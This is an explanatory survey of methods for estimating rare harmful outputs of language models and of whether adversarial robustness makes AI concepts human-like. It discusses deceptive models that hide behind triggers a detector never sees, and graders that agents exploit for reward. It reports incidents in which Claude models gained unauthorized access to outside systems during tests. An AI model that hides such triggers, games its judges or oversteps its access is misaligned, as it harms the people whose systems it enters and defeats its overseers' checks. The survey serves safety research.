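By the 3/n rule, three million trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million uses. They can't distinguish a system that fails once in ten million uses from one that fails once in a trillion. To estimate the rate of rarer failures, a developer has to choose test cases differently, extrapolate from near-failures, or calculate the risk from the model's parameters.

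### Importance sampling

Suppose one request in 10,000 to the hospital's backup agent contains a forged support ticket, and the agent deletes a protected backup in response to one forged ticket in 1,000. It then fails once in ten million requests, and a random test would need about 100 million requests to find ten failures. The vendor can instead test the agent on 10,000 forged tickets, which should also produce about ten failures. Forged tickets are 10,000 times as common in this test as in use, so the vendor weights each failure by 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in ten million.

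Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester draws k cases from a proposal distribution q, which makes failures more common, and weights each case by its real probability p divided by its probability under q:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failure that p can. The vendor's test does not meet this condition because it contains no ordinary requests. If the agent also failed on one ordinary request in a million, its true failure rate would be 11 times the estimate, and testing more forged tickets would not reveal this.

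Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's answers. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, made by partly removing its refusal direction. Both versions assign an exact probability to any answer, so the importance weights can be calculated exactly. Removing more of the refusal direction produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the original would write, which makes the estimate less precise. They therefore blend the two models' predictions, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

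The method is useful because so many harmful answers are rare but possible. These are the results for all five models on the 313 harmful requests, as the share that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
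| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 answers, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. However, the main comparison left out requests that drew no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary answers, which are the ones where a developer most needs the method. Nobody has checked its smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

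Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of safety when users will phrase the question in thousands of ways.

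This approach needs access to the model's parameters and a judge that recognizes harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason first.

### Sampling without a separate proposal

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every word from the original model but devotes more samples to answers that seem to be turning harmful. At several points during generation, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups, using signals such as the model's internal activations. It then copies answers in the small groups and drops some from the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

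Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look suspicious. The method might continue 50 copies from the suspicious group, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 from the rest, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the suspicious copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, 100 answers sampled the ordinary way would probably include no harmful ones.

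Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the answers are grouped. Poor grouping only makes it less precise, though a single run can find no failures and return zero. If the developer changes the definition of harm, they can compute a new estimate from the same answers. A proposal tuned to the old definition might rarely produce the newly forbidden answers.

### Forecasting the worst request

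Both methods estimate the risk from a given request, but a deployed model will receive far more requests than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of them using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model misbehaves, and convert it to a score:

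s = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of requests that score above s) = a·s + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. Their forecast for the worst of n requests is the score that, according to the extended line, only one request in n exceeds.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The model might give no harmful answers in either test, but making the test ten times larger has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which gives probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

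Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some forecasts were much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

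Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Importance sampling could reduce the compute these measurements need. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which made the test easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

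This kind of forecast assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, which is false if attackers adapt. It also assumes that the tail can be extrapolated from the ten highest scores. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, its scores on ordinary prompts provide no evidence of the danger. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many requests as a developer tests.

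### Estimating without an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the risk even when nobody can find a failure or anything close to one. Its problem is to calculate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from a distribution D

where M(x) is the model's output and C is a catastrophe detector that returns 1 when it fires.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The detector then fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

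Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this idea on language models with one to four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. As "failures", they chose specific next tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get the true probabilities, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

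Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how often the target token would score highest under that distribution. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent.

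Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are large. In 1,000 runs, the first part is large in five and the second in four, but they are never both large in the same run. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, and both parts are large in 20 of them. The token's estimated probability is therefore 20 in a million, although no run produced it.

Both versions of importance sampling still outperformed quadratic logit decomposition, which outperformed a simple method that assumed a normal distribution. The test suited importance sampling because Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, which makes the weights easy to calculate. Quadratic logit decomposition also assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which is often false.

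Importance sampling would fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. ARC points out that finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but that estimating the hash's probability is easy if the output is treated as random. Activation extrapolation might also offer a new way to train models. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it uses the failures that the search finds. Training it to lower an estimate made from activations could reduce failures that nobody has found, which is the aim of relaxed adversarial training.

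### Scoring the estimates

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

loss = r − log r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who needs an estimate doesn't have those.

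Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets developers choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduce a method that starts from typical activations, then repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the target and generates new ones nearby. If the method keeps a tenth of the activations in each of six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million.

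The new method did better than quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, except in the two-layer model, where the methods nearly tied. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it, but should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before comparing methods.

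### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any kind of neural network, some algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same amount of time. The algorithm receives the network's parameters and a short explanation of their structure, and it must be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined this term, but the main idea is that the estimate must never depend on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

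Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tests 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 0.0001, the contribution of those 100 inputs alone, until someone supplied an explanation of why the others should behave the same way. This caution is useful when a model may be deceptive.

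ARC believes the principle because, if an average differs from a simple prediction by more than chance allows, the difference must have some structural cause, which an explanation could identify. In May 2026 it reported a result for an especially simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic neural networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

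For a network whose layers each have n units, reaching a typical error of ε takes

Sampling: time proportional to n² / ε²

The new algorithm: time proportional to n / ε²

The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof requires a small ε, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In tests with the more common ReLU units, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm sometimes matched sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about 1,000-fold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm still often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code.

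The gain was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks to output 1 only when an internal value passed a high threshold, and gave the algorithm about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. Its typical error was below 30% even for events that happened about once in 570,000 inputs. For events that rare, sampling did worse than always guessing zero.

### Why trained networks are harder

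Random parameters keep the activations close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order cumulants approximate the distribution well. Training selects the parameters for a purpose, which can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the algorithm has no method for identifying which ones to track.

Training can also produce calculations that depend on one another. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two results match. The results will always match, but an estimator that models one layer at a time may treat them as unrelated coin flips and put the chance of a match at 50%.

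ARC plans to record new structure as it forms during training, because the finished parameters may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes that building an explanation of the model this way will take no more compute than training it, which would still roughly double the total compute.

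This remains a plan. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Even very small trained networks are hard to explain, and ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet explained. Real inputs are another obstacle, since no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about these inputs from samples, because training hasn't shaped the inputs to look safe, but it has barely begun working on this problem.

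### What each method assumes

| Method | What the developer must know about inputs | What could hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered copy | The request to test | The copy rarely or never gives that kind of harmful answer |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | The request to test | Harmful answers give no early sign |
| Extreme value forecast | A sample of requests like those in use | The risk jumps suddenly instead of following the trend |
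| Mechanistic estimation | A mathematical description of the inputs | The explanation leaves out the structure that causes it |

Every method also needs a working detector, since any kind of failure that it always misses stays out of all four estimates.

For a language model in use today, importance sampling is the most practical choice when the developer has the model's parameters and a good idea of what failure looks like. An extreme value forecast can then extend the results to more requests of the same kind. Mechanistic estimation can't yet do either for a trained model of useful size.

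### Whether a deceptive model would stand out

ARC wants to estimate such small probabilities partly because it thinks the estimates could expose deceptive alignment. A deceptive model has to judge whether each input is a test or a real opportunity to act against its developers. Even if it is extremely good at this, it will probably occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and attempt something catastrophic. If that happens once in a trillion tests, developers are very unlikely to see it, but an estimate might reveal the risk. An honest model would almost never attempt a catastrophe by accident, so the estimate only needs to be accurate enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

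The argument fails if the deceptive model can identify harmful actions that the detector can never recognize, or if false alarms on honest models are more common than the deceptive model's mistakes.

It also fails if the model expects an input that the developers leave out of the distribution D, such as the answer to a cryptographic puzzle or news of an event that only the model can predict. Adding random text to D would in principle cover every possible trigger, but the factors of RSA-2048 would appear less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Any realistic rate of false alarms would be far higher than that.

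More realistically, a red team (people or models that search for failures) could define a process for generating inputs. The developers could then estimate how likely that process is to find a failure eventually, even if it has found none so far. This estimate still leaves out any trigger that the process can't generate. In the longer term, ARC hopes to include all the information the model has about its future inputs. Otherwise, the estimated risk could be close to zero for a model that is almost certain to receive its trigger.

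## Whether robust models see more as humans do

Adversarial training might also help alignment more directly, by making a model's concepts more like ours. A classifier trained to ignore changes that people can't see may come to rely on visible features, such as ears and wheels. A catastrophe detector whose concept of "injury" matched ours would be easier to trust on unfamiliar inputs. Nearly all the evidence on whether adversarial training has this effect comes from image classifiers.

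### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

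E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an adversary can make it unreliable with a small change to the input. For example, the average of the 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model predicts the label almost perfectly until an adversary shifts each feature slightly.

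To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, change its pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and label it "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
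|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like to people will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a classifier that scores 43.7% must have learned from the invisible changes some feature that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

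In a second experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained classifier to alter the training images so that they mainly contained the features it relied on. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes these as "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of parameters.

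A model that uses a pattern people can't see is not necessarily making a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use such patterns in our own categories if we could recognize them. If one of them predicted a disease, a doctor might want the model to keep using it.

### Turning a classifier's activations back into images

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what robust classifiers keep. They took the activations R(x) just before a network's final decision, started from one image x₁, and changed it until its activations matched those of a second image x₂:

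minimize over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

Researchers altered one image until a network represented it almost exactly like a second image. With an ordinary network, the altered image still looked much like the first, but with an adversarially trained network it resembled the second, even for kinds of objects that were not in the training data. The evidence consists mainly of pictures, though, and the researchers did not test how well people recognized them.

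In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognize model metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations as natural ones at a chosen layer of a model. The researchers made each metamer by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the activations matched. If a model ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognize its metamers.

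In each experiment, about 20 people sorted images into 16 categories. People found metamers from the last layers of all ten standard vision models almost impossible to recognize, although the models classified them as easily as the originals. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognize, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Speech models gave broadly similar results. But no model's late-layer metamers were as recognizable as natural images or sounds.

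More robust models did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models it was only 0.31, which could be chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two models that changes in architecture had made about equally robust, and one's metamers were much more recognizable than the other's. They conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but that robustness itself is not the cause.

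When people could not recognize a model's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual models. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers matched to several models at once can look natural. The search method matters too. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a search that did not use gradients found images that a standard network's late layers treat as equivalent, and other networks recognized these images far more often than metamers.

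### Mistakes that people share

If robust models see more as we do, some of their adversarial examples should fool us. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine categories. The changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130.

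Image changes computed from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes computed from an adversarially trained network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Adversarial training narrowed the gap in sensitivity between networks and people, but people still needed changes about twice as large for the same effect.

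*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images that its best classifier got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label these images, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those 727, the classifier and most of the people made the same mistake.

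That leaves 1,902 failures on images that were still recognizable. With the unrecognizable images removed, the network was 79.5% accurate, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. The estimate assumes that people would get every image right that the network did, and three researchers are a very small sample.

### Images on which robust models disagree

The most direct test so far is discouraging. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The researchers made 1,008 such images using pairs of four leading robust classifiers, and ten people chose between the two labels for each image.

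The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each image paired two classifiers that gave opposite answers. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. The majority view of the other nine participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

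Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images, which is a fairer comparison. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

Adversarial training of this kind directly controls what a classifier does only on images close to its training images, but alignment researchers expect many of the dangerous inputs to be unusual images further away.

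### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to one concept. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every image that it places in the class with more than 90% confidence:

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence until it passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions in two ways.

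The **participation ratio** uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The **two-nearest-neighbour estimate** compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the second distance is more than m times the first for a fraction m⁻ᵈ of samples. The median ratio is therefore about 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20. When a set has many dimensions, the method gives only a lower limit, because an accurate estimate would need an enormous number of samples.

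A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. These are the results for a typical class:

| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 or more |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the standard network confidently classifies a vast number of images as cats that no person would. Results were similar for larger images. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was about the same for a prompt made of random letters.

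Salvatore and colleagues think this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills almost all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060.

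Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random noise was further from them. Most samples from the manifolds still looked like noise. But in a network that was 71% accurate under attack, people could recognize samples of horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios (a measure of dimension) of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% accuracy under attack produced a recognizable dog and horse at ratios of about 300. One with 43% accuracy had ratios of at least 1,397 and produced nothing recognizable.

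### Does robustness require human-like concepts?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't become fully robust until their concepts have about as few dimensions as ours. Across their 18 networks, lower dimension correlated with greater robustness, but adversarial training could be causing both separately. Nobody had trained any of these networks specifically to have fewer dimensions. A better test would be to reduce the dimension without using adversarial examples, then check whether the network becomes more robust.

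The two measurements are also not independent. If a tiny change is enough for a network to classify noise as a cat, the samples will still be almost pure noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. A short distance from noise therefore produces a high measured dimension almost automatically, so the link between them supports the theory less than it seems to. The 90% threshold may also matter, because robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident about real photographs that they classify correctly, and only unusually strong examples would reach 90%.

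The claim is false as a strict requirement under the usual definition of robustness. A classifier could label every photograph correctly, even after any small change, and still call all random noise "cat". Its "cat" set would then have nearly 3,072 dimensions. Real networks don't seem to behave this way. Salvatore and colleagues found that when a network's "truck" set was far from noise, it was also far from photographs of other things. Their study is good evidence that current classifiers accept far too many images as members of a class, and that robust ones accept fewer.

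### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence on language models, and none of it compares their concepts with people's. Salvatore and colleagues only conjecture that the same problem exists in text, where a huge number of gibberish sequences might all lead a model to the same next word.

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens. One copy had adversarial training on its word representations. Both remained more than 99% accurate at identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, Elimadi found 1,196 features active on this task in the adversarially trained copy and 1,612 in the other.

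Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that could reproduce each copy's behaviour. To reproduce 95% of it, the robust copy needed 2,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000. But to reproduce 70%, the robust copy needed 1,000 and the ordinary one 512. Robust training may therefore make a model easier for an overseer to understand, though having fewer features doesn't mean that those features match human concepts.

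*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests why there are fewer features in robust models. In tests on artificial data, adversarially trained models dropped exactly the non-robust features. In images, people can often see the features that remain. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that this does not hold for some other kinds of data, where adversarial training can make a model's behaviour harder to explain.

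### Perceiving and valuing

More human-like perception would mainly help with benign failures. Redwood's classifier missed some injuries because it did not understand the sentences describing them, and the hospital's agent might delete a backup after mistaking it for a duplicate. A malign failure doesn't require such a mistake. An agent could recognize a protected backup as an administrator would and still delete it because that was the quickest way to free up space.

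Salvatore and colleagues point out that perception and values both require good behaviour over an exponentially large number of inputs. Solving that problem for perception would not solve it for values, because people who see the same things still want different things. Gaziv and colleagues warn that their method could help someone subtly disrupt what people perceive. A model with human-like perception and the wrong aims might also be better at deceiving its overseers, since deceiving people requires understanding how they see the world.

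## Whether robustness is the main obstacle

Many researchers who accept that AI systems are easy to attack still think alignment depends more on something else, such as how an agent's goals work or how quickly people can correct its mistakes. Their objections matter when resources are limited, because hardening a judge takes time that could go to isolating the system or improving its training data.

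### Agents that want high marks

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the need for a robust grader often comes from a bad design. In the design he had in mind, an agent proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the agent's main goal is to find the plan with the highest score. This gives the agent an incentive to look for the grader's mistakes, since a terrible plan meets that goal if the grader scores it highly enough.

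Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about what she would rate as hard work. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate any plan that involves the gym, so he spends more time there. If he became intelligent enough, he might find an argument that made her give him an absurdly high rating for doing nothing. The other child cares about working hard, so he has no reason to exploit his mother's mistakes.

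The problem gets worse as the agent considers more plans. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the grader's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the grader will overrate the highest-rated of three plans by 0.85 points, the highest-rated of 1,000 by 3.2 and the highest-rated of a million by 4.9. Real errors could be much larger, because a long enough list will include plans that manipulate the grader. Turner thinks people mostly avoid this problem because they choose among a few ordinary plans.

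Turner would instead train an agent to hold the value itself. On this view, values are influences on decisions that become active in particular situations, and they don't have to be sound in every situation. A man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home can stay away from it if he knows this about himself. Similarly, an agent that wants to make diamonds would avoid lines of thought that might corrupt this aim, because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

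Rohin Shah replied that this moves the problem into training. If a developer mistakenly rewards an agent for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value the pictures, and will then use all its intelligence to pursue them. Turner had argued that a value can lose some of its parts and still work, but Shah was concerned that training might add a wrong part. Shah also thought errors in a grader were acceptable as long as the agent couldn't exploit them.

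Steven Byrnes made a similar point about the programmer, who no longer appears in Turner's example. An agent might think it has found a clever new way to make diamonds, while the programmer sees it as exploiting a loophole in the word "diamond". Byrnes thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change. After they talked, Turner clarified that the criticism applies to agents whose main or only aim is a high score, not to every agent that evaluates its plans.

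Turner's argument removes one requirement, since an agent that holds the right value doesn't need an internal grader that can withstand its own search. But Turner explicitly left aside the use of graders in training, where a reward model's errors can still shape what the agent learns to value. The holiday home example is also a poor guide to security, because nobody is trying to lure the man inside. Turner imagines a person with a value that takes over only when they see a certain QR code, and expects that value to make little difference in the long run. In a deployed agent, anyone who knew the code could use such a value as a backdoor.

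Turner and Shah also disagreed about research priorities. Turner expected researchers to spend less time on graders that nothing can exploit and more on how training shapes motives. Shah would still work on debate and interpretability, partly to notice when an agent had learned a slightly wrong value.

### Correcting the judge as it fails

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to FAR.AI's warning about vulnerable helper models by arguing that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model if people keep labelling the language model's latest answers. He reasoned that any exploit will appear in those answers, where people can mark it down, so the reward model only has to be accurate about the kind of answers the language model gives now.

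On this view, a less robust reward model just requires more labels. Greenblatt's impression was that larger models learn from fewer labels, so the number required should fall as models grow. Labelers still have to recognize the exploits, which Greenblatt considers a separate problem.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI agreed up to a point, but thought the number of labels could become enormous. If the reward model generalizes from each correction, the number might grow steadily with the difficulty of the task. If people have to correct most exploits individually, it might grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the language model directly. Gleave also noted that models remain vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, and saw no reason to expect the accidental version in RLHF to work better. In a later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, fresh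 labels reduced overoptimization without eliminating it, a result that falls between the two views.

They also disagreed about how much harm an exploited reward model does. Greenblatt expected it to make the product less useful, and expected companies to fix the problem early for commercial reasons. Gleave worried that even a short period of rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen some part of the model being trained that works against its developers. Later training might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection.

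Gleave suggested a way to avoid this. Developers would train against the current reward model, collect labels on whatever exploits appeared, and then retrain the earlier saved version with the corrected reward model. They could repeat this until people approved of the result, so that training would never reward the final model for the exploits people had caught. The extra labels and computing time would also be a measure of the real burden of a vulnerable reward model.

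### When correction comes too late

Greenblatt was discussing low-stakes problems, and supported adversarial training as protection against high-stakes failures, where correction comes too late. Correction can also come too late for a failure that goes unnoticed for a long time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. One case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In seven months without correction,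 the hospital's backup agent would handle about 42,000 requests.

Developers don't always fix a problem quickly after finding it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents reported that summer to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the reports it publishes with new models.

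A developer who plans to rely on correction should therefore estimate the whole delay, including the time to notice a failure, understand it and retrain the model. Christiano's low-stakes condition then sets a limit on the damage the system could do during that delay.

### Designing for judges that fail

FAR.AI itself does not recommend putting most of the effort into robustness, which it considers a crowded field that has made modest progress. It prefers fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of the AI systems involved can be fooled. The equivalent in computer security is limiting what each program is allowed to do, so that a flaw in one does less damage.

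One way to do this is to isolate the tool from the model. If developers use the tool only for inspection, the model should not be able to query it, and the results should not affect the model's training.

Developers can also use several judges, in the hope that at least one will catch each attack. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. But if the judges share a weakness that 5% of attacks exploit, at least 50 in 1,000 will get through. FAR.AI warns that attacks often transfer between models, and that a capable model could combine several attacks. It recommends judges of different kinds, such as one that tests the model's behaviour and another that examines its internal workings.

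A third approach is to put less optimization pressure on the judge. Developers can start with a model that imitates people and improve it with only limited reinforcement learning. They can also return regularly to an earlier version of the model and retrain it with the latest judge, as Gleave suggested. The judge can then have flaws, as long as the same exploit doesn't work repeatedly. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the previous one, the previous one may have been exploiting the old judge.

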